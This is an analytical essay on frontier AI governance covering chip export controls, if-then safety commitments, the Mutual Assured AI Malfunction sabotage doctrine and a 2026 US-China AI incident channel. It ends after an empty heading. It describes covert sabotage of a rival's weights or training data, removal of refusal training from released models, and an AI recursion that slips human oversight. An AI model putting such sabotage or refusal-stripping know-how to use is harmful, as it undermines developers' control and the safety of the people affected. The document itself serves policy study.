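# Deterrence norms, compute visibility and gated access to dangerous biological and cyber capabilities in frontier AI policy

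## The three levers and the terms they depend on

Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. Policy proposals for limiting the harm they could do use three main levers. Deterrence norms are understandings among states about how each will respond to a dangerous AI project or incident, and they act on government decisions. Compute visibility makes AI chips and large training runs known to regulators or rival states, so it acts on hardware and the companies that operate it. Gated access acts on users by letting only approved people reach a hazardous capability, such as detailed help with engineering a pathogen or breaking into computer networks.

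The three levers are connected. A deterrence norm between rivals needs some form of compute visibility, because a government cannot respond to a project it cannot detect. Gated access works only while the developer keeps control of the model, because anyone who steals a working copy can use it without applying for access.

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. In 2023, leading AI companies began publishing safety frameworks, which name the capabilities that would require a company to add safeguards. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had one, and sixteen companies had said they intended to adopt something similar, according to a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute. In 2026, attention moved to who may use a finished model, as developers restricted some releases, including Claude Mythos Preview,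 an Anthropic model with strong cyberattack skills. Of the three levers, deterrence has by far the oldest theory, but it has been used the least in AI.

### Why a state can count chips but cannot recall weights

Developers train a model by having computers process a vast body of text or other data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and modify it. Running a model, called inference, means passing a new input through the trained weights to get an answer. Training and inference both use compute, the processing power of AI chips.

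Engineers measure training compute as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and chip speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training, so 20,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10¹⁹. At full speed, they would need about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold above which a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. Real clusters run well below full speed and would take months.

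Activity on that scale is hard to hide. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling and networking. They argue that compute is the easiest ingredient of AI to govern because officials can detect, measure and withhold it, and because few firms supply it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

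Weights and published ideas lack these properties. Every download of a file creates another copy that survives if the original is deleted, whereas chip capacity in use by one person is unavailable to anyone else, and the chip's owner can unplug it. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. The Carnegie Endowment stresses that people who hold released weights may also be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Running one copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips, too few for an inspector to notice. Control over weights therefore has to come before release or theft, whereas a government can still restrict chips at the factory, at the border or in the data centre.

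The October 2022 chip controls applied this reasoning to a rival state. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, announced two rules to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced chips, develop supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. Exporters now needed licences for the listed chips and for equipment bound for advanced chip factories in China, and licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial. The rules took effect in steps between 7 and 21 October. The Bureau cited China's military use of such chips, including in developing weapons of mass destruction, as well as surveillance and human rights abuses.

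*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the controls reversed nearly thirty years of trade policy. They had a gap from the start, and Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly weaker chips that the Bureau itself judged nearly as good for training. Washington widened the rules in October 2023 and issued further major updates in December 2024 and January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, whose quality startled financial markets, on H800 chips, which the rules did not cover until October 2023. R1 is therefore fair evidence against the controls as Washington wrote them, but weaker evidence that a state cannot withhold chips, since nobody had yet tried to withhold these. The United States also cannot withhold chips alone, because the Netherlands and Japan control parts of the supply chain and, as CSIS notes, their laws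 give them fewer tools.

Counting chips also gives an inspector only limited information. A satellite image can show a data centre but not which model runs inside, and most AI compute goes to running models rather than training them. To learn more, an inspector needs the owner to monitor and report what customers do, which raises privacy concerns. Sastry and colleagues add that operators could hide a facility underground, that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and that some specialised models could be dangerous while using little compute.

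### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

To deter a state is to discourage it from an act it might otherwise commit. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as when a developer guards its model weights so well that spies expect to fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, as when a government promises sanctions against the spies' country.

Some classic theorists consider denial more persuasive than punishment. Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *What Deters and Why*, a RAND study for the US Army, trace the argument to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who wrote in 1959 that an adversary can recognise defences fairly easily but must guess whether the defender intends to punish. Carrying out a punishment also risks escalation.

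Any such threat has to meet three conditions: the other side's act must be observable, the threat must be credible, and restraint must bring a reward, if only the reward of being left alone. The economist Roger Myerson gives a compact way to see why. For Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, the deterrent value of a punishment is proportional to a difference:

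P(punishment if the rival acts) − P(punishment if the rival refrains)

If a rival expects punishment with probability 0.8 when it acts and 0.1 when it refrains, refraining lowers the probability by 0.7. If it expects 0.8 either way, it has no less chance of being punished for refraining, so even a frightening threat does not deter it.

Myerson's formula omits errors of observation, but they are easy to add. Let *d* be the chance that a state detects a forbidden project, *f* the chance that it mistakes a permitted project for a forbidden one, and *c* the chance that it carries out its threat once convinced. The difference becomes *c*(*d* − *f*). With *c* at 0.9, good intelligence (*d* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1) yields 0.72, while poor intelligence (*d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.3) yields 0.18. Greater resolve cannot make up the shortfall, because with poor intelligence the difference is only 0.2 even if the state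 is certain to carry out its threat (*c* = 1).

This is probably the condition that AI strains most. Under a proposed regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that the United States and China would have to follow each other's progress closely enough to know when to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI, finds a similar assumption in an earlier proposal for a moratorium backed by airstrikes on rogue data centres. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), outsiders must be able to monitor and interrupt some stage of progress in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

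Credibility has two parts, capability and will, and Defense Priorities (2025), a US foreign-policy think tank, adds that the adversary must perceive both. Clear statements seem to help. Mazarr and colleagues analysed 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to deter attacks on other countries, and found no failure in which it had been entirely clear about its interests and intentions. The sample is small, and it covers invasions, which everyone can see. A training run can be secret, so the finding applies to AI only by analogy.

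Restraint is the condition that governments tend to neglect. A rival that expects new demands after every concession may reasonably prefer to fight now. Myerson thinks powerful countries have particular trouble convincing others of their restraint, because others suspect them of using their strength opportunistically. In the RAND cases, too, aggressors acted more often out of desperation than opportunism, and the most intensely motivated could be impossible to deter. A government that believed a rival's AI project threatened its survival would presumably be that motivated, and threats without assurances might only make it move faster or hide its activities.

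The economist Thomas Schelling identified two further difficulties in the 1960s. Deterrence keeps an adversary from starting something, while what he called compellence makes an adversary stop or undo something. *The Art of Commitment* explains that compellence is harder because the threatening side usually has to act first and keep up the pressure until the other gives way. A threat that prevents a training run from starting may therefore fail to halt one already under way. Schelling also described "salami tactics", in which an adversary advances by steps too small to justify the threatened response. These tactics suit AI development because a project can grow by a few thousand chips at a time.

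Schelling's suggested remedy was a reputation for occasionally overreacting to small trespasses. Myerson, who builds on Schelling, wants the response to be as predictable as possible. The formula suggests that the two views are compatible as long as only violators are punished. Unpredictable punishment of minor breaches may close loopholes, but if it also falls on states that comply, it reduces the difference between how a state fares when it complies and when it violates, and deterrence depends on that difference.

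### Rules written before the emergency

If vague limits are easily eroded, there is a case for setting clear ones early, before anyone knows whom they will bind. The simplest such rule is the if-then commitment, under which a developer whose model has capability X must delay release or further development until safeguard Y is in place.

The Carnegie Endowment gives an example of an if-then commitment in which the tripwire capability is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that he would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer of a model with this capability may offer it only in ways that reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to extract that advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Models below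 the tripwire face no extra requirements.

If-then commitments are attractive because people can sign up to them without agreeing on when, or whether, the danger will arrive. A speaker in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* says that much of the disagreement over AI policy comes from intuitions about the speed of progress. These commitments let the parties instead discuss specific threats, the tests that would reveal them and the safeguards they would require. Setting rules early also gives developers time to build the safeguards, some of which do not yet exist in reliable form. For example, when the Carnegie primer appeared in 2024, users could still get around models' refusals with certain patterns of dialogue.

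The other two levers have the same form. A reporting law requires a developer to notify the government if a training run exceeds a compute threshold, and a deterrence norm sets out how a state will respond if a rival exceeds a given limit.

All of this depends on how well the triggering condition is drafted. Compute is a convenient trigger because it can be quantified, but Sastry and colleagues warn that it is only a rough proxy for capability and that regulators would have to revise thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. A capability trigger is closer to the actual concern but harder to measure. Myerson doubts that any finite set of words can mark the boundary exactly, since an adversary may satisfy the letter of a condition while defeating its purpose. He would state general principles and rely on independent observers to interpret them. That may work between states with an attentive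 audience, but a company's engineers deciding whether to release a model next week need a more definite condition.

### Four senses of openness

Critics say that all three levers reduce openness, which can mean at least four things. One is published research, meaning papers, algorithms and data that anyone may read and build on. Another is the release of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may copy, run on private machines and alter without the developer's permission or control.

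Broad access to a service is a separate sense. A company can let the public use a model through a website without publishing its weights or methods, and it can still refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. The last sense is privacy of computing, the freedom to run programs on owned or rented chips without telling a government what they do. This privacy protects trade secrets as well as people. Sastry and colleagues worry that compute reports would attract spies, and they propose exempting small-scale computing and developing monitoring methods that preserve privacy.

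A measure can be very burdensome in one of these senses and hardly at all in another. A duty to report large training runs somewhat reduces the privacy of a few very large developers but leaves scientists free to publish. A ban on releasing the weights of dangerous models would not affect privacy or the public service, but it would hurt researchers who need to alter a model to study it. Gated access burdens ordinary users of the service, including hospitals and small software firms that want the restricted capability for defence and have to prove that they deserve it.

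## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known plan for deterrence between states over AI, comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before the rival could finish it. Since every government can foresee this, none could count on finishing such a project.

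A rival government would have reason to fear the project whether it succeeded or went wrong. If the developers kept control of a superintelligence, their country could acquire weapons and missile defences that nobody else could match, perhaps good enough to cancel out nuclear deterrence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put less weight on any single weapon than on how quickly the leading country could field one breakthrough after another. They point out that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. If the developers lost control, the system would endanger everyone, including the rival and the developers' own allies.

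Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research autonomously and each generation designs the next. Human oversight would be weakest at that stage, and a small lead could grow quickly. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could pull decisively ahead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into one that nobody closes.

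*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, gives a better reason for doubt. A country can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and a disarming attack that missed a few dozen warheads would still invite retaliation. Even an early superintelligence might not overcome these obstacles. Delaney nonetheless estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect to be almost powerless after an American breakthrough, and deterrence depends more on that expectation than on whether it is correct.

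### The ladder from espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalating sabotage. Intelligence agencies start by spying on a rival's project to learn what to target. They can then move to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with the weights or training data, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The precedent is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. If covert sabotage is too slow or too subtle, a state can launch open cyberattacks, for instance to disable a data centre's cooling or the power station that supplies it. The next steps are missile strikes on data centres and then threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary, and they say they are not advocating attacks.

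Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions goes further than theirs. It includes frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the continental United States. The list shows that escalation has no natural limit, though he expects the likelihood of an action to fall steeply as its severity rises.

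Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is already the default situation, and that governments need only recognise it rather than create it by treaty. Frontier projects need enormous above-ground data centres that give off a lot of heat. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the fragile supply chain for the best chips for months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which compares several ways the world might handle advanced AI, agrees that a regime of threatened sabotage may be a default, but adds that stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough capacity to sabotage them.

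The word "default" is ambiguous here. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether the paper predicts MAIM or recommends it, and Delaney later concluded that it does both. The prediction rests mostly on motive and means, which can deter a rival only if it also perceives the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to catch up with strategic reality. They compare MAIM to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which either side can destroy the other even after being attacked, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but this describes a regime that could emerge, not one that was working in 2025.

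### Making sabotage safer

States that fear each other's AI projects might attack at unpredictable moments. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose several measures to make deterrence more stable. Governments would declare their escalation ladders, so that the victim of a cyberattack does not mistake it for the start of a general war. They would put large data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people. They would also give each other some transparency into those data centres, to help a potential attacker distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that runs public chatbots.

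Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival could read as a drastic escalation, because states can't deter a project they can't disable. Delaney concludes that supporters of MAIM might refrain from the highest level of cybersecurity. But gated access depends on secure weights, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves warn about terrorists with capable AI hackers and virologists. Their plan seems to need security strong enough to stop a criminal gang but weak enough to let in a foreign intelligence service. That leaves little room for error, and a mistake in either direction could do serious harm.

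### An illustration of when sabotage pays

Suppose a government is deciding whether to sabotage a rival's project. Let *s* be the chance that the sabotage works, *p* the chance that the project would otherwise bring the rival dominance, and *L* the government's loss if it did. Let *C* be the cost of the operation, *q* the chance that it sets off a wider conflict, and *E* the cost of that conflict. Sabotage pays when:

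*s* × *p* × *L* > *C* + *q* × *E*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *s* = 0.5, *L* = 100, *C* = 1, *q* = 0.05 and *E* = 100. The right-hand side is then 1 + 5 = 6. The government attacks if *p* is 0.2, which makes the left-hand side 10, but holds back if *p* is 0.1, which makes it 5. The break-even value of *p* is 0.12, so a modest revision to an intelligence estimate can determine whether the government attacks, even if nothing has changed in the rival's laboratories.

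Intelligence services may get *p* badly wrong. Suppose there are 100 rival projects, of which 10 would really bring dominance. A government with no further information would set *p* at 0.1 and leave them all alone. If it has poor intelligence, which detects half of the dangerous projects and raises a false alarm over three in ten of the harmless ones, it receives 32 alarms, of which 5 are correct. An alarm therefore raises *p* to about 0.16, which is above break-even, so a government that follows the inequality attacks all 32 projects. It hits 27 harmless ones and misses 5 dangerous ones. With good intelligence, which detects nine in ten and raises a false alarm over one in ten, it attacks 18 projects, and half of those attacks are still mistakes. In both cases the government is acting rationally, because the loss it fears is large enough to justify attacking on weak evidence.

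A rival can change some of the other quantities too. If it hardens its data centres until *s* falls to 0.25, the break-even value of *p* doubles to 0.24. If it threatens retaliation convincingly enough to raise *q* to 0.49, sabotage is not worthwhile even when dominance is certain. Stabilising measures such as remote data centres and declared escalation ladders lower *q*, and with *q* at 0.02 the break-even value drops to 0.06. Sabotage that is less likely to start a war is a more credible threat, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues want, but a government will also resort to it on thinner evidence. Whether that trade-off is a good one depends on how well each side can see what the other is doing.

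### What each side can see

In an August 2025 critique in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold accepts the logic of MAIM but expects both Washington and Beijing to misread what they observe. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they may be poor guides to progress because a new algorithm, architecture or way of learning from less data can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. American analysts could just as easily make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile advanced chips and inferring a rush to build superintelligence when the government is preparing a national cloud computing service.

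Arnold adds that spies would have to watch many places, including at least a dozen American developers. He also says Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate than Western ones, although the models they release openly reveal some information. A government might also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced. Spying can itself do harm, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal the results as well. The worst case is a spiral in which each side fears that the other is about to attack and concludes that it must attack first.

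Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but deny that MAIM is to blame. They argue that any race to superintelligence would leave governments guessing about each other, with or without a doctrine of sabotage, and that states with no way to signal or inspect would be more likely to panic. They mention checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres as remedies, and argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the strong reason they need to adopt such measures quickly.

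This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but a less good reason to think that MAIM solves it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats to come first and transparency to follow, so for a time governments would be ready to attack but still have poor intelligence, like the government with 27 false alarms in the illustration above. Arnold makes a related point about the original paper, which looks to AI-assisted verification for a distant future in which development is less centralised. The tools do not yet exist and may arrive too late.

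A government's failure to believe what its intelligence implies could be as serious as a failure to gather it. Delaney thinks China could follow the technical work inside American projects fairly closely, and that an acceleration lasting months or years would give it time to react. But he also notes that more of China's influential figures than America's seem sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

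### Vague red lines

A red line is the point at which a state promises to act. Nuclear strategists have an obvious one because a missile launch is a discrete event, but AI research becomes automated gradually. Delaney notes that this leaves room for Schelling's salami tactics, in which the United States would advance in steps too small to give China a clear occasion to intervene. In MIRI's response to the paper, David Abecassis objects that even a good red line might be useless, because a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

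Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their proposal does contain a red line, which is the recursion itself. If a rival has a huge fleet of AI systems building the next generation without human direction, they say, disruption is clearly warranted. They add that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier lines with wider margins once they had some transparency. They do accept that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as people in every area) has too little meaning to serve as a threshold.

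They make the bolder claim that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has said how destructive it would have to be, yet no enemy has taken down the US power grid. Laws also constrain people with imprecise words such as "reasonable". Where talks have failed, an early, limited act of sabotage would show the other side that it had gone too far. Delaney similarly notes that NATO countries have never specified exactly what a Russian drone must do before they shoot it down, but Russia is more cautious than it would be if they never shot any down.

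These comparisons are of limited help. Someone who attacks a power grid knows that he is attacking, while a company that automates its research month by month may not know that it has crossed a threshold. "Reasonable" works in law because a court can decide afterwards what it meant. Washington and Beijing have no such court, although they might be able to hold some of the necessary discussions through the channel for AI incidents that they announced in September 2026. RAND's historical cases also favour clarity, though they do not prove that ambiguity fails.

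Two of Hendrycks and Khoja's answers also conflict. Wildeford and Delaney objected that victims would struggle to identify who sabotaged them. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that attribution is unnecessary, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project no matter who the saboteur is. That is plausible if sabotage only has to disrupt the work. But if sabotage is also meant to communicate a limit, the victim must at least know that the failure was deliberate, and preferably know whose limit it crossed.

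### Projects that survive an attack

A government that expects sabotage will prepare for it. It can put its data centres underground, spread a training run across many sites, and keep copies of the model's weights elsewhere. Keeping copies is the cheapest of these precautions because developers routinely save the weights at intervals during training. After an attack, they can resume from the latest copy once they have found enough working chips. Destroying a data centre therefore destroys chips and power equipment and delays the developer, but the model may survive.

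Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such defences are slow and expensive. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, and protection takes money and effort away from research, so a project that hardens itself falls behind. If a rival hardens its project anyway and rejects demands for transparency, other states will at least have learned what it intends. Delaney, who gives both sides, adds that China could plant malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The US government might then hesitate to trust the model with military work, even if it had backups, because they may contain the same flaw.

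The balance probably favours the saboteur for the next few years, but that may change. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is better than a race because it slows both sides down. It also identifies what may be the most serious long-run difficulty, which is that better AI-driven surveillance and security could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If cyberattacks also stopped working, the only threat left would be missiles, which the paper regards as dangerously unstable. States would then have no option between doing nothing and bombing a data centre.

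### Strikes on Amazon's data centres in the 2026 Iran war

The 2026 war between Iran and the United States provided the first real evidence about attacks on large commercial data centres. On 1 March, drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS confirmed the damage, and Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline. It also cites the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, as judging this to be the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud provider.

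The Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that AWS expected a long recovery and that the sites were still offline in mid-September. That same week, Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026) reported that some of the losses were irreversible. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon in Bahrain again, this time with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) presented this as an Iranian claim, which deserves some caution because Iran is a belligerent describing its own success.

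Hendrycks and colleagues look right about physical vulnerability. A few drones put large, modern facilities out of use for more than six months. Fox LA's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry’s vulnerability* notes that the fences and guards at data centers are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. In the inequality, an attacker within range of an undefended site can expect a high *s* and a low *C*. The strikes also support the case for keeping AI projects apart from ordinary services. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery among the disrupted services.

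The strikes are much weaker evidence for deterrence. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that some analysts saw the beginning of a new kind of war, in which AI's strategic role makes data centres into targets. But these were wartime attacks on an enemy's resources, whereas MAIM concerns a peacetime threat meant to prevent a particular project. Iran was already fighting the United States, so the strikes provide little evidence about *q*, the chance of turning peace into war. They also hit two Gulf states, neither of which is a nuclear power. Even their military effect is unclear. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, but it did not disclose whether the attacks had disrupted its operations. AWS told its customers to move their work to other regions, and a well-prepared AI developer would presumably do the same.

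### Preventive attack and escalation

The most serious objection is that a policy of sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive" and warn that a state acting on poor intelligence might attack too early. Delaney gives further reasons for China to hesitate. Strikes on American soil would probably bring fierce retaliation, especially if Washington had publicly committed to retaliating. AI infrastructure is also so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces that the victim might see an attack as much larger than the attacker intended.

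Hendrycks and Khoja think the RAND commentary mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance is already behaving coercively, and its rivals are only trying to preserve a balance of power. They also argue that escalation is unavoidable without cooperative measures, because a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war to waiting for someone else's superintelligence. They argue that a declared escalation ladder at least gives everyone a chance to stop at a cyberattack.

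The argument about self-defence is weaker than it appears. A government under attack will act on its own view of who started the conflict, and an American president whose data centres had just burned would be unlikely to accept that the training run was the first act of aggression. The argument about the alternative is stronger. If superintelligence would push rivals towards war, MAIM should be compared with an unmanaged race rather than with peace. But this depends on whether governments will believe in the danger strongly enough to fight over it. If they do not, a doctrine of sabotage adds a new risk.

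Hendrycks and Khoja also likened MAIM to the continuing American effort to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. Within six months of their essay, American and Israeli forces were striking Tehran and Iranian drones were hitting data centres in the Gulf. The war had many causes and does not prove that pre-emption leads to open conflict, but the case is no longer an example of pre-emption that stayed limited. Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

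### Why delay differs from destruction

The name MAIM invites comparison with MAD, and many critics have accepted the invitation. Under MAD, each side refrains from striking because the other could still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this in a formal model. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the cost of nuclear war and *I* the fixed cost of acting. A first strike becomes worthwhile only if the prize exceeds:

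*V\** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, a strike with an even chance of success needs a prize of 102, and one with a one-in-ten chance needs a prize of 910. States are therefore less willing to strike first when war would be more destructive and the enemy's arsenal is safer. In the paper's model of an AI race, the corresponding threshold does not depend on *D*. Waiting does not reduce the risk of catastrophe, since a rival may cause it anyway, so fear of disaster gives no state a reason to hold back.

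Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear mutual assured destruction and say that critics have taken a teaching analogy too literally. MAIM relies on pre-emption, so it needs neither a secure second strike nor certainty about who attacked, which answers several objections. The formal result even supports their case slightly, because a credible threat of sabotage would penalize states that race but not those that wait.

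The reply also leaves in place another difference: nuclear retaliation leaves a country far worse off than if it had never attacked, while successful sabotage leaves it without its AI project. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state which halts voluntarily loses the same thing, so it may as well try. Abecassis likewise doubts that sabotage does enough harm to stop a determined rival. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose finishing is worth *W* to the racing state, sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, and the race costs the state *K*, including the cost of protecting itself. Racing then yields (1 − *s*)*W* − *K* on average. If halting yields nothing, the state will race unless *K* exceeds (1 − *s*)*W*. With *W* = 100 and *s* = 0.5, the race would have to cost it more than 50 to deter it.

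Hendrycks and Khoja answer mainly that MAIM would raise *K*. A racing state would have to spend heavily on protection and endure repeated interference, knowing that worse could follow. They also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence whatever the consequences, since threats tied to the riskiest methods, above all recursion, would push it towards safer ones. Their goal is delay, so MAIM only has to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

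This is probably the most sensible version of the proposal, and it is much more modest than its name suggests. It also changes the saboteur's calculation. If a delay spares the saboteur only 40% of the expected loss, the break-even value of *p* in the earlier illustration rises from 0.12 to 0.3. If the saboteur must attack again whenever the rival rebuilds, five attacks that each have a 5% risk of starting a wider conflict carry a 23% chance of starting at least one. Delay is worthwhile if diplomats use the time, but it may not be if they don't.

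### Odds and alternatives

Delaney has estimated the probability of the whole chain. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to be disempowered, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%, so the whole chain is improbable on his figures even though each step is more likely than not. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and the second depends heavily on the third, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight.

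It also separates the forecast from the question of whether anyone should want MAIM. Someone who thinks developers have little chance of making superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, and would advise keeping data centres remote and exposed. Someone who thinks nuclear war is the greater danger will not accept that risk, and would advise hardening and dispersing them.

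MAIM does little to reward restraint. In the calculation above, a state gains nothing by halting, and any benefit from halting would reduce the threat needed to make it stop. The most obvious benefit would be that its rival stops too. Delaney thinks that a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own projects in exchange for limits on American ones. He suggests that the United States could add a ban on helping overthrow foreign governments to the rules governing its models, though he doubts that any promise would bind a country that had become all-powerful.

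Two of the RAND critics have since developed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would replace the threat of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, would have the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than race or try to slow anyone down. Resilience is practical because a government can start building it on its own, but it also lowers *s*, so a country that follows this advice becomes harder to deter by sabotage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

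A moratorium would face the same difficulty Arnold found in MAIM, because a state that cannot tell whether its rival is complying has reason to defect first. Delaney therefore counts verification research among the few investments that make sense whichever side of the argument is right.

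## The US-China channel for AI incidents

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. They had not agreed on a moratorium or red lines for AI, which would be much bigger steps. The channel needs none of the inspections that a moratorium would require, because each government reports on itself. Its usefulness depends on details that neither government has published.

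### From Lima to Washington

The nearest precedent between the two countries is from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government recorded the commitment in its own summary of the meeting, and the leaders signed nothing. The commitment changed little for the United States, whose 2022 nuclear policy review already required a human in any decision to launch. The leaders did not say how either side could check that the other was keeping the commitment.

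Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry later confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on it (South China Morning Post, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. The discussion would exclude chip export controls.

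Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The public record consists of two lists of outcomes, one from each government. The American list is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its AI passage, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the same two commitments as the seventh of its eight items, but calls the technology AI.

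Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites China's commerce ministry as saying that Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of their trade talks, and that they held the first session in September. That arrangement may matter more than the choice of name. Xinhua's list also includes a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, to be completed "as soon as possible". An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own, often online) could break into a power company and alarm both economic officials and generals, but neither list indicates who would take the call in that case.

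### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

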